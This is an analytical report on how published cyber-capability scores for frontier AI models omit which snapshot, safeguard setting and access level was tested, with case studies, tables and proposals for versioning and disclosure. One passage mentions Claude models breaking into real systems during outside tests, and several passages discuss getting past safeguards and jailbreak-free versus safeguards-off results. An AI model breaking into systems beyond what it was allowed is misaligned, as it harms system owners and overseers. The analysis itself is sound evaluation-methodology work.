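Anthropic kept the arrangement for its November models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. By then, organisations could apply for Mythos through the cyber programme. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the new system card's opening section, which covers training. His review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), calls both models "Mythos" for convenience unless the difference matters. That is sensible in a long review, but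 a reader who quotes a single sentence from it could attribute a Mythos result to the wrong product or access level.

The 5.2 models also have a new setting that evaluators should report, an optional fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly. Fast mode should make little difference on a test with a token budget, but on a test with a time limit it lets the model generate more text. Anthropic gave the 5.1 models two or six hours per task on ExploitGym. If generating text took all of that time, two hours in fast mode could produce as much text as five hours at normal speed. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the model also waits for programs to run. Even without fast mode, the 5.2 models are up to 30% faster than the 5.1 models, which could raise their scores on a timed test without any increase in skill.

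### Is "safeguards off" the default?

A cyber score reported without a test condition may come from a model tested with its safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests by an outside partner, and describes running without the released models' cyber safeguards as "standard for cybersecurity evaluations".

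The assumption is fairly safe for a developer's own capability tests, but much less safe for anyone else's. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol mostly refused when Kassianik and colleagues tested it from an unverified account. In its September card, Anthropic warned that its ExploitBench results may not be comparable with public leaderboard entries from models tested as deployed. A leaderboard can therefore list a developer's score with safeguards off next to an outsider's score with filters on.

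The incident report also shows why the snapshot matters for conduct as well as skill. One of the four incidents took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February. The incident is good evidence of what that snapshot did, but less certain evidence of how the released model behaves, because the model may have had further training before release.

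### Reports from other developers and evaluators

The table compares how several 2026 reports describe the tested variant with what a user can get.

| Test | Tested variant | What a user can get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Final snapshot, safeguards off | Mythos 5.1 with vetted access; on Fable 5.1, mostly Opus 4.8 for these tasks |
| AISI's tests in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card | A "representative launch checkpoint", and a second snapshot that refused less | GPT-5.5 with filters; vetted defenders get looser ones |
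| AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | Pre-release version, "cyber safeguards disabled" | The released version, with safeguards on |
| AISI and CAISI, American models compared with Kimi K3 | System-level safeguards off | Public versions with those safeguards on |
| Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol | Without OpenAI's deployed cyber safeguards | Sol with safeguards; approved defenders can have the system-level filters removed |
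| Irregular, GLM-5.3 | Officially released snapshot, which refused nothing | The same weights, by download |

Only GLM-5.3 is simple to match to the deployed model. For the closed models, the evaluators make clear that the public versions are more restricted, but they don't always say how much more, as with AISI's phrase "cyber safeguards disabled".

OpenAI's word "representative" would not satisfy STREAM either, because the standard asks whether the tested snapshot was identical to the released one.

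Meta's report on its Code World Model and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card specify the reasoning effort used, but that setting does not identify which snapshot was tested.

### How often outsiders can make the match

Even if a developer names the tested variant, a customer or regulator still has to match it to the model that answers requests today. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether outsiders could do this for nine developers that sell access to their models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21.

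They first checked each developer's most recent public safety evaluation for three things: whether it named a unique identifier for the tested model, whether customers could still request that identifier, and whether it described the method clearly enough for someone else to repeat the test. They also used public documents and ordinary interface access to score the developers on 29 questions about versions, change logs, retirement of old models and similar matters.

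| What the developer provides | Developers out of 9 |
|---|---:|
| Dated or otherwise versioned identifiers | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documentation of an identifier that customers can fix to one snapshot | 5 |
| A public list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names a fixed snapshot customers can request | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the served model is the tested one | 0 |

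The developers publish safety results, often at length, and six of the nine compare them with results from earlier versions. But the developers don't connect the results to a particular snapshot. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, uses the name of the model family, and Abraham and Bucknall found that xAI and Meta did the same.

Anthropic is the only developer that named a fixed snapshot, stating in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had tested the final released one. However, some of its dangerous-capability results were the highest across several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. Abraham and Bucknall called this a partial pass but gave it a full point because their scoring allowed only 0 or 1. For dangerous-capability results, the true figure may be closer to none out of nine.

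The study's main weakness is that one person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the developers again, so the study does not measure how often two raters would agree. The text is also inconsistent about how many developers document changes in behaviour, giving four in words and three in the accompanying code. The totals therefore deserve less weight than the individual findings. OpenAI has the most points, 23 out of 37, but Cohere has a slightly higher percentage because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it.

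The zero in the last row is more reliable. Whenever every developer scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched current and archived documents for a counterexample, and a single one would have disproved the finding. The test in that row is also very demanding, since it requires proof that the weights, hidden instructions and filters all match, which few online services of any kind offer. The result in the row above is a more serious criticism of the industry, because a developer could fix the problem by adding one line to a document.

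### Aliases, and the case of GPT-5

Developers offer aliases so that customers get improvements without changing their programs. Google describes one kind of Gemini alias as always pointing to the latest stable model, and Anthropic tells customers that its aliases "update over time". This makes old test results harder to apply, because an alias may now point to a different model from the one tested.

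DeepSeek has published the clearest record of changes to the model behind an alias. Its alias `deepseek-chat` stayed the same while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases in nineteen months. Someone who repeated a hacking test on that alias three months later would probably have tested a different model, and might have attributed any change in the results to chance or a set-up error. When a developer doesn't publish such changes, customers can only observe that the model they reach under the same name behaves differently.

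Customers can't always tell from a model's name whether it is an alias. A date in the name usually indicates a fixed snapshot, but since the Claude 4.6 generation Anthropic has also used undated names for fixed snapshots. Abraham and Bucknall explain this rule, but elsewhere in their study they give `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an example of an alias, which is hard to reconcile with it. If specialists can get this wrong, a customer who copies a name from a report is unlikely to know whether it refers to a fixed snapshot.

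OpenAI's GPT-5 system card is about forty pages long and gives separate scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". OpenAI's API offers dated snapshots, including `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The card doesn't match the two sets of names, so an auditor who queries the dated snapshot can't be certain that it produced the published scores.

Readers who assume that the tested model was the launch snapshot will probably usually be right. But readers of OpenAI's o1 card who assumed this in 2024 would have been wrong about the dangerous-capability tests. The assumption also becomes less reliable over time, as the developer adds snapshots and moves the alias.

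Matching a tested model to a chatbot is harder still. Seven of the nine developers have both a chatbot and a programming interface, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. Abraham and Bucknall also found no developer whose responses show how a request was routed, although routing can send different requests to different models. So a test through the programming interface, even with a fixed snapshot, may not reflect what a person gets by typing the same request into the chatbot.

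### The same model from different sellers

The same model can also behave differently when customers buy it through a cloud company. Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default for OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's own interface does not. A security researcher who ran the same test on the same GPT-5 snapshot through both could get more blocked requests on Azure. If only the model's name were reported, the two results would seem to contradict each other.

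The weights may also differ. Some hosts *quantize* a model, storing each weight with less precision to save memory and run it faster, which can change its answers. Of the seven hosting companies in the study, only Together AI discloses the precision of each model. It serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same model without disclosing its precision. The effect on hacking scores may well be small, but an evaluator who tests an open-weight model through a host should name the host and, where possible, the precision.

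A host can also keep a model in service after its developer retires it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own interface in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service planned to keep it for another 143 days. In that period, whether the tested model was still deployed depended on the seller.

### Ways to make the match possible

Replicate, a hosting company, uses a better identifier. It labels each deployed version with a *content hash*, a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Changing even one number in the file produces a different code. Old versions stay available under their own hashes, so if an evaluator records the hash during a test, a customer who later requests that version should get exactly the same files.

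Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that developers could tie a test to a fixed version. They are right that the technology exists, and naming a snapshot in a system card doesn't require a hash. But a hash proves less for a closed model than for an open one. Anyone can download an open-weight model and calculate its hash, while customers of a closed model have to trust the developer both to publish the right hash and to run the file it belongs to. The hash also covers only what is in the file, so a developer that runs its filters separately could loosen them without changing the hash.

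Government evaluators could close part of this gap. If AISI recorded the hash of the snapshot it tested, and the developer published the hash of the one it released, readers could check whether the two were identical. They would still have to trust the developer's claim that its servers run the released snapshot, but a false claim would be much riskier because any inspector with access to the weights could expose it.

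Outsiders could instead try to detect a change from the model's behaviour, but repeating the hacking test would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the success rate fell from 60% to 50%, an evaluator would need nearly 400 independent attempts each time the test was run. One set of attempts would cost about $65,000 if each cost $168, the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve on Zero Energy.

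A cheaper check is to send the model a large set of fixed, simple prompts and see whether the pattern of its answers has changed. Other researchers have developed such methods, and Abraham and Bucknall propose using them to decide when a developer must update its documents. The check can show that something has changed since it was last run. It can connect the deployed model to a published test only if the evaluator recorded the tested model's answers to the same prompts with the same safeguards on.

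Contracts may also hinder outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere does so explicitly, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using the service to build competing products. Counting the broader clauses is debatable, since a university that tests a model isn't obviously competing with the developer, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against testing. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under one such clause in July 2025, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Government institutes test by agreement with the developers, so the clauses are mainly a problem for academics, journalists and smaller firms. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test in good faith and publish their methods.

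### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and sets further duties on transparency and monitoring after release. The accompanying Code of Practice adds measures on documentation, monitoring and reporting updates. These duties assume that a regulator can tell which model a document describes. But according to Abraham and Bucknall, such rules often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial" without clearly defining when a developer must disclose it or test again.

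The European Commission has published a threshold for substantial modification, but it is based on computing power and applies mainly to fine-tuning. It therefore suits a new cyber-specific version better than it suits the other differences between variants. Relaxing a filter takes almost no computing power, so the change would fall below the threshold even if it raised scores as sharply as account verification seems to have raised GPT-5.6 Sol's.

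Developers plan such changes in advance. Anthropic said the wide safety margin in Opus 5.5's filters is temporary and will stay in place while it works on reducing false alarms. If it later narrows the margin, the model's name and weights will stay the same but its safeguards will differ, and any test of the September configuration will be out of date.

Abraham and Bucknall would replace the vague wording with separate triggers. A large enough change in ability or refusals would require a full new evaluation, and a measurable drift in behaviour would require new documentation. Developers would have to log any change to a filter, the hidden instructions, routing or the computing power allowed per request within a fixed time. The numerical thresholds they give are illustrative, and they admit that developers might tune their models to stay under any threshold a regulator picks.

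The log would be the most useful part for cyber results because it would cover the changes that are least apparent from a model's name. It could also help attackers by showing them exactly when a filter had been loosened. STREAM's approach to sensitive details would work here too. The developer could give a government institute the full log and publish only the date of each change and the kind of component affected. A reader with an old test result would then at least know whether the safeguards had changed since the test.

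Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework is meant to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice. Under the framework, it gives outside evaluators iterations of a model with harmlessness training, iterations without it, or both. If each published result also included the identifier of the iteration tested, readers could distinguish the model's underlying capabilities from the effects of harmlessness training.

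## Does leaving out the variant mislead readers?

The case against publishing a cyber score without its variant has four premises:

1. Readers take the score to describe the model they know by that name.
2. Variants of one model differ enough to change the conclusion.
3. Readers can't find the missing detail elsewhere.
4. The error can run in either direction, so no standard correction works.

If all four claims are true, a reader who has only a model's name and score will often be wrong about the deployed model, and won't know whether the score is too high or too low for their purpose. But at least one of the claims is less certain than the argument requires.

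### What readers take a score to describe

On 30 April 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) linked to AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5. He wrote that AISI had found the model comparable to Mythos, "but unlike Mythos it's generally available right now." GPT-5.5 was generally available, but OpenAI had given AISI one snapshot that refused less, so the model AISI measured may not have been the one available in ChatGPT.

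Other readers made the same assumption about Claude Mythos Preview. UC Today, a trade publication, judged from AISI's first results that on paper Mythos was not "a dramatic leap in raw cyber task performance", and mentioned that it had struggled with Cooling Tower. That was a fair reading of the early snapshot, but Anthropic's partners had a version that could finish Cooling Tower. The law firm Stephenson Harwood told its readers that AISI could compare Mythos with earlier systems "on a like-for-like basis". The tests were the same, but on The Last Ones AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens and two of the oldest models only 10 million.

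After AISI's second round of tests, Shah (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Mythos "appears to have gained new capabilities" since its launch. Shah quoted AISI's phrase about a "newer" snapshot, but only AISI's copy had changed. Readers need to know how the tested snapshot relates to the one in service, not just that it is newer.

Some experts surely treat such scores as upper limits on what the public can get, and a defender of the current practice could argue that this keeps them from being misled. But an expert can read a score that way only after learning that the safeguards were off, and AISI's April report didn't state the safeguard setting. Anyone who treated its Cooling Tower result as an upper limit would have concluded that Mythos Preview couldn't finish that range. AISI did warn against a different mistake, inferring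 that the model was weak at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

A model may be able to do more than even its safeguards-off score shows. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models' novel behaviour suggested they could do more than the test showed. The same figure probably overstates what an ordinary subscriber would get and understates what the weights can do. Four published readings are far too few to show how common the mistake is, but they include readings by a technical expert and by professional advisers.

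### Whether the differences are larger than noise

Many of the differences between variants could be luck, including the improvement between the two Mythos Preview snapshots on The Last Ones and GLM-5.1's gain from higher reasoning effort. If a test can't distinguish two variants, insisting on naming them may seem fussy.

This objection is stronger for trends. AISI's central estimate of the doubling time before Mythos Preview was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. One mislabelled variant is therefore unlikely to change the finding that progress was rapid, although the same mistake across all the recent models could.

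Whether leaving out the variant misleads readers about a single result depends on how the variants differ. GPT-5.6 Sol's Cybench score rose from 9% to 87% when OpenAI verified the testers' account, far more than chance could explain. Safeguards often change scores this much. The effects of snapshot or effort are usually smaller and may well not show up in a ten-attempt test.

However, more attempts reduce the noise and leave the mismatch as it was. Suppose that a model succeeds half the time, and that the deployed variant's true rate is 10 points lower. If someone uses the published score to estimate the deployed variant's rate, the typical (root-mean-square) error is

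√(0.10² + 0.25/n),

where n is the number of independent attempts and 0.25/n is the variance due to luck. With 10 attempts the error is about 19 points, and it would have been 16 even without the mismatch. With 1,000 attempts the error is still about 10 points, almost all of it from testing the wrong variant. A developer who pays for a large, precise benchmark therefore has more reason to name the variant than one who runs a small test.

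### Details in footnotes and companion documents

Readers can often find the variant if they look for it. For example, it appears in the introduction to the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy post, in OpenAI's note on GPT-5.5 Pro and in Anthropic's reference to an early snapshot of Mythos Preview.

STREAM gives no credit for details that appear only in another document. For example, a company that quotes a benchmark score without the human baseline fails that item even if the benchmark's original paper includes it. McCaslin and colleagues want outsiders to have all the evidence in one place so that nothing important "slips through the cracks". This is strict for a short blog post, where a link and one sentence would satisfy most readers.

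A companion document also helps only if it exists, is consistent with the others and comes out in time. AISI explained the Mythos Preview snapshots a month after its first report, and accounts of the GPT-5.5 snapshot still conflict. Some details are not public. Epoch AI, whose staff know these benchmarks well, could not confirm any further details of XBOW's results with the company when building its cyber index.

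Many readers could identify the variant with an hour's work, so the claim that they can't is too strong. Most won't do that work, though, and in a few cases even a specialist who asks the tester directly won't find out.

### A convention of testing without safeguards

If every evaluator agreed to test with all safeguards off, readers would at least know the direction of the error, because the public version could only do worse. Developers' own capability tests are already close to this convention, and extending it would make rankings fairer and stop developers from choosing whichever condition suited them. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier complaints that companies published only the results with safeguards on, which made models look less dangerous. They also cite complaints that, on general benchmarks, some companies tried several variants or compared their models with rivals' outdated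 scores.

But the convention would fix only the error that comes from safeguards. An early snapshot or a low token cap can still make the score too low. Removing safeguards also doesn't reliably raise the score. McCaslin and colleagues note that in OpenAI's o1 system card, the version with safeguards outscored the version without them on two chemical and biological tests.

Even if readers knew whether a published score was too high or too low for a subscriber, they wouldn't know by how much. Suppose the published score is 60% with every safeguard off. If the released model has the same skill and refuses 98% of such requests at random, a subscriber will succeed about 1% of the time (0.60 × 0.02), so the published score is 59 points too high. But if the tested snapshot was an early one, the released model might succeed in 75% of the attempts it makes. If it also refuses only 5% of requests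 and no filter blocks the rest, a subscriber will succeed about 71% of the time (0.75 × 0.95), so the published score is 11 points too low.

Outsiders often couldn't follow the convention anyway, because an academic with an ordinary account can't switch off a developer's filters. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing both with and without safeguards, which shows readers the size of the gap between the two results as well as its direction.

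### Security and commercial secrecy

Developers sometimes have good reasons not to publish a detail, such as how testers got past a filter. A safeguards-off result may also draw attention to what a criminal would gain from a jailbreak, but an impressive score reported without its test condition does that just as well. Most facts about the variant, such as that testers used the released weights with filters off, carry very little risk. They are nothing like the examples of hazardous information that McCaslin and colleagues give, which include how to acquire a weapon or complete a critical part of an attack.

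Commercial secrecy is a better reason for leaving out some details. Snapshot dates could show rivals how quickly a company trains its models, and a list of every snapshot tested could show how it chose the final one. But a developer can avoid revealing this by labelling the snapshots A and B and stating which one it released.

STREAM allows sensitive details to go to a third party instead of the public, which answers both concerns. The third party must then add its own statement to the report. For a cyber test, the statement could be as short as "We compared the two snapshots, and the tested weights are the ones on sale."

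Attestation by an outside body works only if the body states whether the score applies to the deployed model. "An outside body has seen the details" would reassure readers without telling them that. Independence is also hard to arrange. AISI depends on developers for early access, and when AISI ran the test itself, a different body should attest to the details.

McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars. Those cars, too, behaved differently in tests than they did for customers. Nothing suggests that AI developers leave out the variant to deceive. Haste is a more likely cause, since McCaslin and colleagues describe several teams and outside evaluators working on each report under intense time pressure. Their three-page template would probably help more than any argument about secrecy.

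### Which test is relevant to whom

Whether a score misleads readers also depends on whose abilities they want to estimate. The table lists five kinds of people, the variant each could run, and the closest published result.

| Person | What they can run | Most useful test | Closest published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | The deployed model with all its safeguards | The released snapshot through an ordinary account, including attempts to get round the safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol from an unverified account, 9.4% on Cybench |
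| Vetted customer | The same weights with looser filters, or a cyber-specific version | That version, with that customer's permissions | GPT-6 Cyber, working exploits for 948 Linux flaws |
| Someone who defeats the safeguards | The released weights with some or all safeguards out of action | The released snapshot with the same safeguards off, plus a measure of how often jailbreaks work | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 runs on Zero Energy |
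| Thief of the weights | The weights without filters, and whatever further training the thief can afford | A helpful-only or fine-tuned version, at its best effort level and with a large token budget | GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained further and still rated below "Critical" |
| Downloader of open weights | The published weights, which the downloader can also retrain | The published snapshot, both unaltered and with its refusals trained away | GLM-5.3, 3 of 13 scenarios with no refusals |

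None of the published results fits perfectly. The Cybench runs, for instance, didn't include serious attempts to get past Sol's safeguards, and AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

For a closed model, a result can still be evidence about people in other rows. If an ordinary user can carry out an attack, so can a thief with the same weights and enough computing power. An ordinary user is very unlikely to manage an attack that a well-equipped tester can't carry out with the weights and no safeguards. It is harder to infer what a vetted customer could do, because a cyber-specific version such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has had different training.

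The forecast that people could download a model like GPT-6.2 Astra by about April 2027 assumed a lag of 4 or 5 months. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tests for the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Using the newer range would widen the forecast to between March and June 2027.

### How omissions add up in Epoch AI's index

Any information missing from a score is also missing from an index that uses it. Epoch AI explains where each number in its cyber index came from in the appendix to its analysis of Mythos Preview, so readers can trace what happens to the information about the variant between the source and the index.

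The scores come from system cards, launch posts, public leaderboards, research papers and charts. Epoch AI read many of AISI's results off published plots. Misreading a curve by half a step on The Last Ones would change a score by only 1.6 percentage points. A wrong label would matter more, and The Decoder's "GPT-5.5-Cyber" caption may have been wrong.

When OpenAI had published several scores for one model on CVE-Bench or on its capture-the-flag tasks, Epoch AI kept the most recent. That is sensible if the newer score corrects a mistake, but OpenAI's later scores for older models can come from later snapshots. The index may therefore count skill that a model gained after launch as skill it had at launch.

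The benchmarks also allow different numbers of attempts. Most score the average single attempt, but Anthropic's test on blockchain contracts counts a success in any of 8 attempts, and OpenAI's tests count a success in any of 12 or 16. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 10% with one attempt, 57% with 8, 72% with 12 and 81% with 16. This distorts an index of this type less than one might expect, because the index estimates how hard each benchmark is, and a generous rule that applies to every model just makes the benchmark count as easier.

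Comparisons are most misleading when models on the same benchmark were treated differently. For CyberGym, Epoch AI started from the public leaderboard, replaced one Claude score with a figure from a later system card, and added GPT-5.5-Cyber, a cyber-specific version, to a list of mostly general models. For ExploitBench, it scored most models on each flaw by the better of their results with and without "nudging", a form of extra prompting. It didn't have the full runs for the April version of Mythos Preview, so it used the average from the benchmark's website. Picking the better of two noisy results raises a score a little even if nudging does nothing, so this rule probably understated Mythos Preview's lead slightly.

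Mythos Preview's 100% on the blockchain test comes from a remark that it had exploited "every vulnerability tested". Readers cannot tell from the remark which snapshot or how many of the 405 contracts the testers used, yet Epoch AI names this benchmark as one of four behind much of the model's lead.

Epoch AI's appendix has no rule for safeguards or reasoning effort. Some of the resulting errors will cancel out. In a simple average of 15 benchmarks, independent errors of about 10 points each would leave an error of only about 2.6 points in the average (10/√15). But if one developer's scores all came from safeguards-off tests and a rival's all came from outsiders with ordinary accounts, the errors would be in the same direction and the average would still be off by 10 points. A confidence interval calculated from the scores alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

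Epoch AI separated the two Mythos Preview snapshots when others were treating them as one. It also tested its assumption about what share of ExploitGym's flaws a model could possibly exploit, and found that the results hardly changed for any figure of 50% or more. It could run a similar test for variants by recalculating the index without any score whose safeguard setting is unknown. If Mythos Preview stayed about 7 months ahead of trend, the missing details would matter much less.

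### Four versions of Model X

In the earlier example, an invented developer announced that "Model X completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts." The announcement would be accurate in each of the cases below, where the range has 32 steps, like The Last Ones.

Suppose the testers used the released snapshot through an ordinary paid account, with every safeguard on and no jailbreaks. Then any subscriber could probably repeat the attack, and the safeguards are close to useless against it. If the filters had an independent chance c of stopping the model at each of the 32 steps, its chance of finishing would be at most (1 − c)³², which reaches 60% only if c is about 1.6% or less. In that case, the developer should tighten the filters or restrict access immediately.

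The result would be much less urgent if the testers had used a helpful-only version with no filters, at an effort level that customers can't select. It would show that someone who stole the weights could carry out the attack, and 60% would be a cautious estimate for a thief who could train the model further. It wouldn't show what a subscriber could get from the model. The developer could reasonably keep Model X on sale while spending more on guarding the weights.

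The testers may instead have had an early snapshot with the filters off and the refusal training in place, and all four failures may have been refusals. In that case, Model X finished the range in all six attempts that it didn't refuse. Six successes in six attempts give a 95% Wilson interval of 61% to 100%, compared with 31% to 83% for six in ten. If the developer trained the model for another six weeks before release, the released version may be even more capable. The headline figure would then understate the model's skill, and the developer would need to test the final snapshot before deciding how to release it.

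Finally, "Model X" may be shorthand for a cyber-specific version that only vetted defenders can use and that the developer trained on exercises by the test range's designers. A security firm with access could expect useful help on networks like the range, but perhaps much less on its clients' real networks. The general Model X might complete the range just as often or not at all, and nobody could tell which without testing that model.
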